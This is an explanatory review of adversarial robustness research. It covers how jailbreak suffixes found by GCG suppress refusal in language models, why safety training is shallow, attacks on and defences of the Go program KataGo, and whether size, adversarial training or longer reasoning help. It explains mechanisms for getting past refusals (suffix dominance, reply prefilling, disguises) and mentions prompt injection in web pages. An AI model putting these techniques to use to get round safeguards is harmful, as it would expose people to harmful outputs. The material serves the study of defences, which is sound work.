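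The researchers then looked at the eight attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally draw on the words of the request. With the adversarial suffix added, they drew on the suffix instead, and their contribution to refusal fell sharply. The experiment tested only one suffix on one model, so it could not show whether other suffixes work the same way.

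### Blocking and restoring the suffix's influence

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied far more suffixes in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, optimising each for one harmful request. They then combined the suffixes with 741 harmful instructions to make almost 900,000 prompts. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

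To find which later tokens a suffix acts through, the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to one group of those tokens at a time in 1,000 successful attacks. Nearly every attack failed when they blocked attention to the template tokens just before the reply. Blocking attention to other tokens, such as the opening words of the reply, only occasionally made an attack fail.

A suffix does more than produce the agreeable opening that GCG optimises it to produce. Blocking the same route might stop attacks only by preventing that opening, so Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied the opening themselves. When they supplied a single agreeing word, blocking the route still made almost every attack fail. When they supplied a full agreeing phrase, it made more than 60% of attacks fail for most suffixes. Many suffixes also raised the rate of harmful answers, compared with a meaningless suffix, when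 the agreeing phrase was already in place.

They also tried the reverse experiment on 300 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair made the same request, but one had a suffix that worked and the other had a suffix that failed. The researchers copied what attention had delivered to the template tokens in the successful run into the failed run, without changing the failed prompt. In most pairs, the model then gave a harmful answer. Extending the copying to the first few tokens of the reply made the attack slightly more successful. The copied signal includes everything that attention brought to those tokens, not only the suffix's part, so this experiment is stronger evidence of where the attack succeeds than of where the signal comes from. The blocking experiment gives better evidence of the source because it cut off only the suffix.

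### Measuring how far a suffix dominates

At each layer, attention adds a vector Y to the activations of the last template token. Y is the sum of the contributions Yᵢ from all the tokens up to that point. Ben-Tov and colleagues define the dominance score of a group of tokens T, such as the suffix, as

D(T) = ( Σ Yᵢ over i in T ) · Y / ‖Y‖²

The score measures how much of the total vector comes from the group. Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request (0, 1) and all other tokens (1, 0). The total is (4, 2), with a squared length of 20, so the suffix scores 14/20 = 0.7, the request 0.1 and the rest 0.2. The scores always add up to 1, but a contribution pointing against the total gets a negative score.

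The researchers compared 100 GCG suffixes with five other kinds of added text on 30 harmful instructions. The other texts were random characters or words, irrelevant facts, instructions about style, insistent demands for a harmless opening such as a greeting, and handwritten jailbreaks demanding that the model agree and cooperate. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, successful GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as the other texts, including the handwritten jailbreaks, and the harmful instruction's own contribution almost vanished. In one example traced layer by layer, the instruction's contribution began to fade after layer 7, and the suffix dominated after layer 15.

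Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to dominate more. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between dominance at layer 20 and the share of requests on which the suffix worked was 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.47 to 0.62. This moderate correlation leaves most of the variation unexplained, and it disappeared in the first and last layers. But it persisted when the researchers measured dominance only on prompts that the model had refused, so dominance is not just a by-product of success.

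The researchers also weakened the effect directly. They cut the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's message to the template tokens to a tenth of their strength, without using information about which words belonged to a suffix. On sets of prompts chosen so that about 60% of attacks worked before the change, the success rate fell to 9.3% on Gemma 2, 16.3% on Qwen 2.5 and 23.7% on Llama 3.1. Scores on two tests of ordinary usefulness fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. This supports the view that dominance causes much of the harm, although a new search against the altered models might find suffixes that work in some other way.

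### Why the first few tokens matter so much

The template tokens are a weak point partly because of how developers train models to refuse. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with the base models from which developers had made them. They fed both versions 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers already written, and at each token of the answer measured how differently the two would continue. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

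Σ p(w) · log( p(w) / q(w) ), summed over all tokens w

where p is the chat model's probability for the next token and q is the base model's. It is zero when the two models agree. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than later on. Safety training had mostly changed how answers begin.

Training can look sufficient even if it changes only the first token of a harmful answer. Suppose that token has a probability of 0.5, and the rest of the answer, given that token, also has a probability of 0.5. If training cuts the first probability to 0.0001 and leaves the second alone, the probability of the whole answer falls from 0.25 to 0.00005. The model will almost never give that answer unprompted, but it is as likely as before to finish it once the first token is in place.

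Qi and colleagues also found that starting a reply with a refusal is nearly enough to make a model safe. The base version of Llama 2, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of their test instructions. When they made its replies start with "I cannot", the figure fell to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot", to 2.1%. In ordinary text, such phrases are rarely followed by the thing refused, so the base model has already learned this pattern. Safety training only needs to make the opening likely. Llama 2's chat version began 96.1% of its replies to these instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

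Standard training does little to teach the model more than this. People who write example answers do not write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. When a model learns from ratings of its own answers, it soon stops producing harmful openings, so training rarely penalises what would follow them.

To test whether this shallowness matters, Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 further on examples in which a refusal interrupts a harmful answer after up to 100 tokens. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases before this training and 2.8% afterwards. When they supplied 40 tokens, the rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. GCG's success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another. The training almost eliminated the attack that relies only on a harmful opening, but almost a fifth of the suffix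 attacks still succeeded. This agrees with the blocking experiments, in which suffixes had an effect beyond the opening.

Training can also make refusal less shallow. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), staged training suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer. Prateek Mittal, one of Qi's co-authors, said in Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper training is necessary for stronger defences but not sufficient.

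### Recognising harm and refusing it

If the request's contribution almost vanishes, the model might not detect that the request is harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that models encode whether a request is harmful and whether they will refuse it as two different signals, stored at different tokens. Activations at the last token of the request cluster by whether the prompt is harmful, even when the model complies, while those at the last template token cluster by whether the model will refuse.

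In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers tested the difference by following a harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm. Models switched from "No" to "Certainly" when the researchers pushed the activations along the harmfulness direction, but mostly kept answering "No" when they pushed along the refusal direction. A commenter in the paper's LessWrong discussion objected that a model that answers "No" to a question has not refused anything, so the second result may show that the direction fails to produce a real refusal. One of the researchers replied that the direction seems to make refusal words more likely and might not represent a decision to decline. This fits the shallow training that Qi and colleagues describe.

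Under some jailbreaks, the refusal signal falls while the harmfulness signal stays high. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) measured this for an attack in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply. In four models, a detector run on the activations still classified the requests as harmful, with scores between 0.91 and 0.98, while the models complied. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B the refusal and harmfulness directions diverge most in the late layers, which would make it easier to suppress refusal without removing the harmfulness signal.

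The separation may also explain why two findings about suffixes appear to conflict. Arditi and colleagues observed that a suffix suppressed the refusal direction, but they note an earlier finding that suffixes left the representation of harmfulness largely intact. Both can be true if the studies measured different signals. But the direct evidence for suffixes is still limited, because the most precise measurements of an intact harmfulness signal come from a different attack.

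### Which suffixes transfer to other requests

The refusal direction also helps predict which requests a suffix will work on. Ball and colleagues tested four possible predictors. Let v be the refusal direction, a the activations for a request alone, and a′ the activations for the same request with the suffix.

- The request's refusal activation is a · v, which shows how strongly the request triggers refusal by itself.
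- The suffix push is a · v − a′ · v, the distance that the suffix moves the activations away from refusal.
- The orthogonal shift is the size of the change in all directions at right angles to v.
- Similarity of meaning is the cosine of the angle between vectors that represent two requests, the one used to find the suffix and the one under attack.

For each model, Ball and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to 990,000 combinations of suffix and request, leaving out the request for which each suffix was made. They first used each predictor alone, then combined all of them except similarity. The coefficients below are the change in the log-odds of success when a predictor rises by one standard deviation. Those in parentheses are not statistically significant.

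| Predictor | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning, alone | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Refusal activation, alone | (0.31) | −1.54 | (0.08) | (0.07) |
| Suffix push, alone | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Orthogonal shift, alone | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Refusal activation, joint | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | (−0.18) |
| Suffix push, joint | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
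| Orthogonal shift, joint | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

A coefficient of 2.59 multiplies the odds by about 13. If a suffix had a 1% chance of working on a request, increasing the push by one standard deviation would raise the chance to about 12%. The same increase in similarity of meaning would raise it to less than 1.3%. The similarity figures in the table come from a separate language model. Similarity computed from the attacked model's own activations predicted success somewhat better, with coefficients of up to 0.65, but explained less than 5% of the variation.

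By itself, a request's refusal activation predicts success only in Vicuna, but in the joint analysis, which also includes how far the suffix pushes the request away from refusal, it predicts success in three of the four models. This is partly because a request that strongly triggers refusal leaves more room for a large push, so the two predictors tend to rise together and hide each other's effects. Among requests that the suffix has pushed equally far, one that started nearer to refusal also ends nearer to it.

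The joint predictors explain between 50% and 69% of the variation in three models but only 19% in Llama 3.2. Ball and colleagues found much the same pattern when they applied suffixes from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, but suffixes from Qwen worked too rarely on Llama 3.2 to show a pattern. These are correlations, and measuring the push requires running the model on the same combination whose outcome is being predicted. The analysis shows what successful suffixes do just before the reply, but not why certain strings of tokens have that effect.

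### Suffixes that carry a format

A suffix might have this effect because it contains something meaningful to the model, much as the altered photographs in the image experiments contained patterns that really predicted a label. In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for such content. They collected harmless questions with answers rewritten as poems or structured lists, and optimised suffixes that made a model answer in one of these formats.

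The poem suffix made Llama 2 answer about 87% of new harmless questions in verse, and the list suffix produced lists about as often. But the list suffix also made the model comply with 67.8% of harmful requests, while the poem suffix made it comply with none. On Mistral, which has weaker safeguards, both suffixes led to harmful answers most of the time.

The researchers also optimised suffixes on harmful answers and then added them to harmless questions. Some produced a recognisable style. One made Llama 2 answer in bullet points 78% of the time, and others led to repetition or simple computer programs. They suspect that bullet points appear because many harmful answers are step-by-step instructions. Not all the suffixes produced a visible style, and several that did were lists of numbers that match no real tokens, so nobody could type them.

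How strongly a suffix affects style also doesn't always match how well it works as a jailbreak. The poem suffix had a strong effect on style but none on Llama 2's refusals. Another suffix turned answers into stories in fewer than 30% of cases but made the same model comply with 93.5% of harmful requests.

Zhao, Li and colleagues attribute the difference between lists and poems to how much each suffix influences the model's final activations. They compared the activations for a harmful request plus suffix with those for the request alone and for the suffix alone. With the poem suffix, the combination resembled the request alone, with a correlation of 0.95. With the list suffix, it resembled the suffix more than the request, with a correlation of 0.78. Both figures are for suffixes made of numbers rather than tokens. A meaningful feature can therefore jailbreak a model, but apparently only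 if it outweighs the request.

### A hidden language or a drowned-out request

Suffixes might be messages in a language that only models understand. The best evidence that models can read such text comes from *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers searched for garbled versions of short passages that two models could translate back into English, then gave the garbled text to five other models with plain questions about its content. The passages described invented things, so the models could not answer from memory. The five models answered 80% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 98% for the original text and 54% for the same words shuffled with exclamation marks added. On simple arithmetic problems, the figures were 54%, 88% and 27%, respectively.

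*Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) describes unintelligible prompts that make models behave much as ordinary prompts do, and that work across models. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) reports that gibberish optimised to make a model produce a chosen text is more orderly than random tokens but less orderly than natural language.

But the garbled passages are closer to damaged English than to a new language. The search started from the original words, and many of them remain. One example, an arithmetic problem about starfish, still contains *seastar*, *collected*, *arms* and the number 14. Duan and colleagues conclude that models ignore the irrelevant tokens and infer the meaning from the rest, which a patient person could partly do too. GCG is not designed to preserve the meaning of any sentence, so a model's ability to read garbled passages does not show that a jailbreak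 suffix has a translation.

Ben-Tov and colleagues found that GCG suffixes dominated the template tokens far more than readable pleas to cooperate did. If a suffix were a disguised plea, the two should affect the model in roughly the same way. The difference favours the other reading, that a suffix works by suppressing the request's influence.

That reading needs a qualification, because a successfully attacked model still answers the request, which it could not do if the suffix had erased the request everywhere. The dominance score covers only the last token before the reply, and attention lets each later token draw on the request directly. The suffix probably drowns out the request at the point where the model would begin to refuse, while the rest of the reply can still use it. Given shallow safety training, a failure at that point is often enough for the attack to succeed.

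Drowning out also does not explain why particular tokens succeed. Random strings of the same length leave refusal intact, so the model must be responding to something specific in the suffix. This may be a format, like the structured list, in some cases and a pattern that people would not recognise in others. The two readings can both be partly right, since learned features may be what makes a suffix strong enough to dominate the rest of the prompt.

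All of these suffix experiments used open models with at most 13 billion parameters, and most used GCG or a close relative. Outside researchers cannot inspect the activations of the leading commercial models, so they cannot tell whether a suffix that works on those models acts the same way. Even in the small models, Ben-Tov and colleagues mainly measured how much a suffix contributes to the template tokens. They did not determine which directions the suffix strengthens at those tokens, or how those directions relate to the refusal direction.

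## Retraining and redesigning Go programs to resist attack

Once researchers understand an attack, they can try to train the weakness out of the system or rebuild the system without it. They have tried both on Go programs. Tseng and colleagues chose Go because defence should be easier there than almost anywhere else. KataGo already plays far better than people on average, and an attacker has at most 362 options on any turn, one for each point on the board plus a pass. An image classifier may lose some accuracy if it ignores non-robust features, but a Go program need not trade strength for robustness, because Go is a zero-sum game in which perfect play can't be exploited. The defenders also knew which attack they had to stop, and the way to stop it is easy to explain to a novice.

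### Three definitions of robustness

An image classifier is usually considered robust if it gives the same answer after an attacker changes the picture slightly. Go has no obvious equivalent of a slight change, so Tseng and colleagues proposed three other tests of robustness.

The first is whether the program makes losing mistakes that a person would avoid. A hypothetical all-knowing observer can pause a game at any point and ask a person of ordinary skill to choose the next few moves. The program is human-robust if the observer can never find a point at which the person would reliably do much better. The observer picks the moment because the person would otherwise have to foresee the program's errors or outplay it everywhere. The person must also choose the right move for a reason. Some beginners can spoil a trap by accident because they rush to capture stones that are already doomed, and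 they would lose this protection as they improved.

The second test is how much computation an attacker needs. For a program π and a tolerated loss rate expressed through p, it is

R_p(π) = min { C(T) : Pr(π_T beats π) ≥ 1 − p }

where T is a way of training an attacker, C(T) is its cost, and π_T is the attacker it produces, which may use no more computation per move than π. Researchers can only find upper limits for this number, since a cheaper method may always exist. If an attacker trained with 9% of the victim's computation wins 75% of its games, the victim's robustness at p = 25% is at most 9% of its own training cost. At p = 50% it can never exceed 100%, because any program wins half its games against a copy of itself.

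The third test measures how quickly a program's results against an attacker improve as the program searches more. Tseng and colleagues compared this with how quickly its results improve against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed.

### Training KataGo on ring positions

KataGo's developers had already tried the most direct remedy, training the program on the cyclic attack. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-made positions based on the attack. Online players then found other rings that KataGo misjudged, and the developers added these too, raising the share to a few tenths of a percent.

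The original adversary's win rate fell sharply after several hundred million training steps and eventually reached zero. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved networks in 2023, and Tseng and colleagues did so twice more. The last column of the table compares the total computation used to produce each attacker, including any earlier adversary it started from, with the total used to produce its victim.

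| KataGo network | Visits per move | Cyclic attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of victim's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The first share is lower than the 14% that Wang and colleagues calculated because Tseng and colleagues put KataGo's training cost higher.

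The May 2024 network gives the clearest evidence, because its developers had just responded to the attack on the December network. In February they added positions from that attack to the training games, and by May the attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the 2023 adversary against the May network for 293 GPU-days, producing the results in the last two rows of the table. They estimate that KataGo's own training between December and May took about 8,000 GPU-days. The new attacker makes KataGo build a larger, more elongated ring. Its win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped training it to save money on computation.

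Retraining therefore taught KataGo to handle the particular rings it had trained on, but not to judge rings in general. It did make KataGo harder to attack. The attacker that beat the December network built nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that few other shapes still worked. Search also helps the retrained networks more. The 2022 network lost 82% of its games at a million visits, while the retrained networks lost a smaller share at 65,536. Still, the retrained networks need only 64 visits, about a thousandth as many, to play at a superhuman level.

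People can still beat the retrained program too. Pelrine studied the new attackers' games and then played against the December network without computer help. He needed more than 20 attempts to copy the attack trained against that network, and he succeeded at 512 visits. The attack with the larger ring was easier to copy and worked on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also looked for attacks that did not use rings. They took an early version of the original adversary, from before it had learned to build rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network. The resulting adversary won 91% of its games at 512 visits, with 6% of the victim's computation.

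This attacker sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly offers it two stones. The attacker captures them, and KataGo expects to capture one stone in return. But the rules forbid that capture because it would repeat an earlier position of the whole board. One of the attacker's dead groups then comes back to life, and KataGo loses the game. A person would not offer the stones, since doing so would gain nothing even if the recapture were allowed. KataGo had trained with the rule against repeating positions, and its inputs mark the moves that the rule forbids.

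In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu described the mistake as a blind spot only two or three moves deep. He found that the network's predictions for these positions stayed the same when he changed the repetition rule. Similar shapes appear fairly often in ordinary games, where the moves come in a different order and the gift is harmless. His best guess is that the network learned that the shape is safe but did not learn the rare case in which the rule changes the result.

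Because the danger is so close, search finds it much more easily than a threatened ring. The attacker's win rate drops steeply above 1,024 visits. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes a game in which Pelrine used the gift attack himself against KataGo limited to one visit. His attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. The attack works only if KataGo rates the gift highly enough to play it but doesn't search that part of the board long enough to find what follows, and a person can hardly arrange both. After KataGo's developers added gift positions to its training, the attacker won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network.

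The gift attack is evidence that Go networks have flaws besides misjudging rings. But KataGo's developers fixed this one quickly, and Tseng and colleagues have not reported a new version of the attack that works, so it looks more like an isolated weakness than the misjudging of rings does.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Perhaps KataGo's developers had used too few ring positions, or too few kinds of them. Tseng and colleagues tested a stronger version of the defence, in which the program trained against a series of attackers instead of positions people had chosen. They started with the undefended network from 2022 and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, the program played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The researchers then froze the program and trained the attacker against it. They repeated this nine times.

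With 256 visits per move, each victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest attacker, and it also beat the earlier ones. It rarely won every game, although the attacker played badly by any normal standard. The defence made the victims somewhat weaker in general. When both sides used 4,096 visits per move, the final victim lost 66% of its games to the network it had started from, but it was still far stronger than any person.

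The researchers trained the ninth attacker against the final victim, then did no further training on the victim. This attacker won 59% of games when the victim used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536, though it had trained only against victims using 512 or fewer. It also won 36% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, without having trained against that network. Although the two defences used different training examples, both left the programs vulnerable to some of the same ring-shaped groups.

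The ninth attacker had an advantage that an outsider would lack, because it descended from attackers trained against every earlier victim. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new attacker against only the final victim, starting from the early version of the original adversary that they had used for the gift attack. The new attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

This attacker learned to use rings without being shown any. It leads the victim to link parts of the ring with bamboo joints, a shape made of two pairs of stones with a one-point gap between them. An opponent normally can't cut a bamboo joint, because if it plays at one of the two cutting points, the defender can connect at the other. Finally, the attacker threatens to cut one of the joints. The victim connects it, which uses up a liberty that the ring needs, and the attacker captures the whole ring. The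 victim could have escaped by capturing any of several attacking stones that were one move from capture.

Tseng and colleagues calculate that this attacker used less than 5% as much computation as the victim, but most of the victim's computation went into KataGo's ordinary training, before the defence began. The nine rounds of defence took about 6,600 GPU-days, including the training of the attackers that the victim practised against. The new attacker took 1,401 GPU-days, only about a fifth as much.

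The 4% win rate at 4,096 visits is the best result for the defence. Another new attacker, trained from the finished original adversary, did about as well, winning 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. Both attackers had stopped improving, but this is only weak evidence that the defence is robust, because the original adversary also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly learned to beat deep search. The victims in the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds also seemed robust when their attackers did badly, but the ninth attacker beat all three.

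This victim fares differently under the three definitions. It fails the first because an amateur could almost always avoid the losing moves. Its resistance to deep search is good against the two fresh attackers but poor against the ninth. The victim needs more extra search to beat the ninth attacker than to beat a copy of itself.

### A transformer in place of the convolutional network

All the Go programs known to be vulnerable to the cyclic attack used convolutional networks, although for two closed-source programs this is only probable. Wu had attributed the vulnerability partly to the way these networks pass information between neighbouring points. In a transformer, every part of the board can draw on every other part within a single layer. If convolution causes the vulnerability, a program built on a transformer should not have it.

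Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a 16-layer vision transformer, a design from image recognition that divides the board into two-by-two patches. The program learned only from its own games, and training took 563 GPU-days. They estimate that it plays about as well as the best humans with 32,768 visits and better than any human with 65,536. It won two of three games against professionals and lost the other after misplaying the Flying Dagger opening. KataGo's developers had taught KataGo that opening with hand-made positions, which the new program did not have.

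The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits without further training. As with Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, even this low rate suggests a shared weakness. After 409 GPU-days of further training, a new version won 78% of its games at 65,536 visits. The attack took nearly three quarters as much compute as training the transformer. Pelrine found the transformer the easiest of these programs to beat with a ring, even at 65,536 visits.

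Sixteen layers may be too few to analyse a ring that covers half the board, so the researchers built a ring on an 11-by-11 board, where the whole position is much smaller. Black was winning, but with 512 visits the program put White's chance of winning at 79.9% on average. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the program also judged the intact ring correctly, putting White's chance at 6.5%.

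They also trained a small convolutional network from scratch in a similar way. The attacker developed against the transformer beat this network too, so the attack does not depend on anything specific to transformers. Both programs became vulnerable early in training and grew more vulnerable as they got stronger. The transformer was somewhat stronger when it became vulnerable than the convolutional network was at that stage, which may mean that transformers resist rings slightly better at a given strength.

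The experiment shows that convolutional networks are not the only ones that misjudge rings, but a much deeper transformer or some other design might still avoid the mistake. Tseng and colleagues mention another team's hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer, which handled cyclic positions better than a similar convolutional network but still misjudged some. The transformer Tseng and colleagues trained shared KataGo's inputs, search and method of self-play, so the experiment cannot separate their possible effects. They think self-play is the most likely cause, but say the problem may lie in deep learning more generally.

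### How many kinds of ring there are

The attackers' rings look quite different, but in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu argued that the particular form each attacker used meant little. Rings differ in size, in whether they contain a large eye, a small one or none, and in how solidly their stones connect. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided. The ring may be in a race to capture another group, with any number of liberties on each side. There may also be a ko fight or another ring inside the first.

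These features combine, so ten features with only two possibilities each would give 1,024 kinds of ring, and most of the features on Wu's list have more than two. An attacker needs to find only one kind that the victim misjudges, and training then makes it better at setting up that kind.

Ordinary fights between large groups are just as varied, but self-play produces many of them. Wu thinks too little of what a network learns from those fights carries over to rings, which are rare in its games. People seem to transfer the knowledge easily. Someone who understands the attack finds all the rings in these experiments about equally easy to handle. The usual defence is to capture the weak group inside the ring before the ring itself is captured.

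This explains why retraining can correct most errors and still fail against an attacker. Suppose a network judges 99% of the 1,024 kinds of ring correctly. Its average performance is excellent, but an attacker can still choose from about ten kinds that it misjudges. In an interview that Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu said that KataGo now judges the vast majority of its old problem positions correctly, but that nobody knows how to make a network reliable on all such positions.

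### KataGo since its switch to transformers

KataGo itself has since moved to transformers for strength and efficiency. According to KataGo's training log, the first official version to support them came out on 29 July 2026. The developers added the first transformers to the public training run on 25 August and stopped accepting training games from older versions of the software on 15 September. Judging by its name, the strongest network in the run now appears to be a transformer. According to the log, the new models are stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones, and training problems are probably still holding them back.

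There appears to be no published test of these networks on cyclic positions or against a newly trained attacker. The earlier transformer experiment gives little reason to expect the new design alone to solve the problem. But the comparison is imperfect, because KataGo's new networks are much stronger and can learn from years of games that include cyclic positions, while the experimental transformer had no examples of them. The new networks are free to download, so anyone with enough computing power could test them.

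Developers still find many of KataGo's errors by hand. In *Go Lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz that members of a computer Go forum collect positions that KataGo misreads and use them for training. This should keep reducing the errors that players come across, but an attacker trained against the latest network searches for errors that players have missed.

### Remedies still to be tested

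Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute. In the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 GPU-days, while training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. A large enough collection of attacks might therefore protect a program fully, if researchers could produce the attacks with less compute. They could, for example, alter the network's internal activations directly until it makes a mistake, then train it to cope with the alteration. They would not need to find a sequence of legal moves that causes each mistake, but the altered activations might not match anything that happens in a real game.

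Other methods replace ordinary self-play with a population of opponents. In one of these, called policy-space response oracles, a program keeps a pool of players π₁ to π_k and assigns each a weight σᵢ. It then trains a new player to do as well as possible against the weighted mixture,

π_(k+1) = argmax over π of Σ σᵢ · u(π, πᵢ)

where u is the average result, and adds the new player to the pool. If everyone in the pool misjudged rings, a new player could gain by attacking them, and later players would then have to learn the defence. Ordinary self-play offers less of this pressure.

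However, the population only helps if training finds the ring attack. The original adversary needed a long curriculum and more than 2,000 GPU-days to find it, and a population would need many such players. Tseng and colleagues point to DeepNash as another promising approach. It approximates unexploitable play without building a population of opponents, and has worked in Stratego, a board game with an even larger game tree than Go.

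A program could also keep learning while someone is attacking it. In these experiments, the researchers sometimes replaced a victim with a newer version while an attacker was training, but no victim learned from its losses to that attacker. A victim that did might adapt before the attacker finished training. This would offer little protection to KataGo, because an attacker can download a copy, freeze it and train against the frozen copy. The approach suits systems that their owners run on their own computers and can update at any time.

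## Whether larger, longer-reasoning or retrained language models resist attack

More search and more training made KataGo harder to beat with rings, but neither stopped the attacks. The closest thing to search in a language model is reasoning, which is text the model writes for itself before it answers. Developers can also make a model larger, train it on attacks, or add programs that check its inputs and outputs.

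### Model size

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of model size separately from that of safety training. They trained open models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters to sort texts into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. They used GCG to search for a suffix that would change the model's classification of each text.

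Larger models resisted attack better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in the Pythia family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a Pythia model with over 50 times as many parameters as another was easier to attack. Size made no difference when the task was to say whether one word was longer than another. Larger chat models resisted harmful requests better than smaller ones, but these models had already received safety training, and Howe and colleagues suspect that larger models learn more from it.

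In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much computation an attacker needs. The table shows two of their attacks on 200 harmful requests. One is GCG, and the other tries a set of ready-made disguises. Compute is the average per request, in trillions of arithmetic operations, at which half the attacks had succeeded.

| Model | GCG success | GCG compute | Disguise success | Disguise compute |
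|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 99% | 20 | 99% | 8 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 81% | 174 | 98% | 13 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 73% | 400 | 94% | 23 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 36% | never reached half | 86% | 21 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, extra safety training | 67% | 189 | 83% | 25 |

GCG needed 20 times as much compute against the largest Qwen2.5 model as against the smallest. Most of the increase is due to model size, since the largest has about 14 times as many parameters and each run of it takes about 14 times as much compute. The disguises worked almost as well on the largest model as on the smallest. GCG's lower success rates are partly due to a very short search of ten steps with 128 candidates each, about one two-hundredth of the original budget.

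Extra safety training had mixed effects. It made Qwen3 more vulnerable to GCG and barely changed how often the disguises worked, but it cut the success rate of a third attack, in which another model keeps rewriting the request, from 98% to 75%. Later training can also undo earlier gains in resistance. The disguises worked on 50% of requests after a model called Tulu 3 was trained to imitate good answers, 67% after it was then trained on preferences between answers, and 90% after training that rewarded answers a program could check.

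### Training on attacks

Howe and colleagues also trained their classifiers against GCG. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 of the attacked texts to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary texts. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and more rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more total computation.

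Models trained against GCG also resisted some new attacks, including a weaker method of finding suffixes. When the researchers moved the adversarial text from the end of the prompt to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their resistance, while small ones kept less. When they moved it to the beginning, no model resisted reliably. KataGo similarly learned to handle the kinds of rings in its training but not new ones.

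To compare the two sides' costs, Howe and colleagues plotted the computation A that an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computation D spent on defensive training. For a model of a given size, the relationship is roughly

A = k · Dˢ

with s below 1 for every size they tested on the spam task. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much would only double the attacker's costs. The balance was even worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. Larger models had a higher k, however, so if the trend continues, attacking a large enough model could cost more than defending it. That extrapolates from fairly small models on a simple task.

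Much of the expense of this training comes from searching for attacks. A cheaper approach, which Tseng and colleagues also suggested for Go programs, is to alter the model's internal activations instead of its input. If h(x) is the model's activations at some layer for input x, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L_θ(h(x) + δ, y) ]

where y is the desired answer, such as a refusal, and ε limits the size of the alteration δ. This avoids the slow search for tokens. Howe and colleagues think this could shift the balance towards the defender, but they did not test it.

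A defence that works against old attacks may fail against an attack designed to beat it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. The original tests of these defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

### Reasoning before answering

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned before answering, without training them on the attacks. In one group of tests, the model had to solve a mathematical problem and ignore a marked passage in which an attacker tried to make it give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. For a fixed amount of effort by the attacker, the attack's success rate usually fell towards zero as the model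 reasoned for longer. The same happened when the model had to answer a question from a web page containing hidden instructions.

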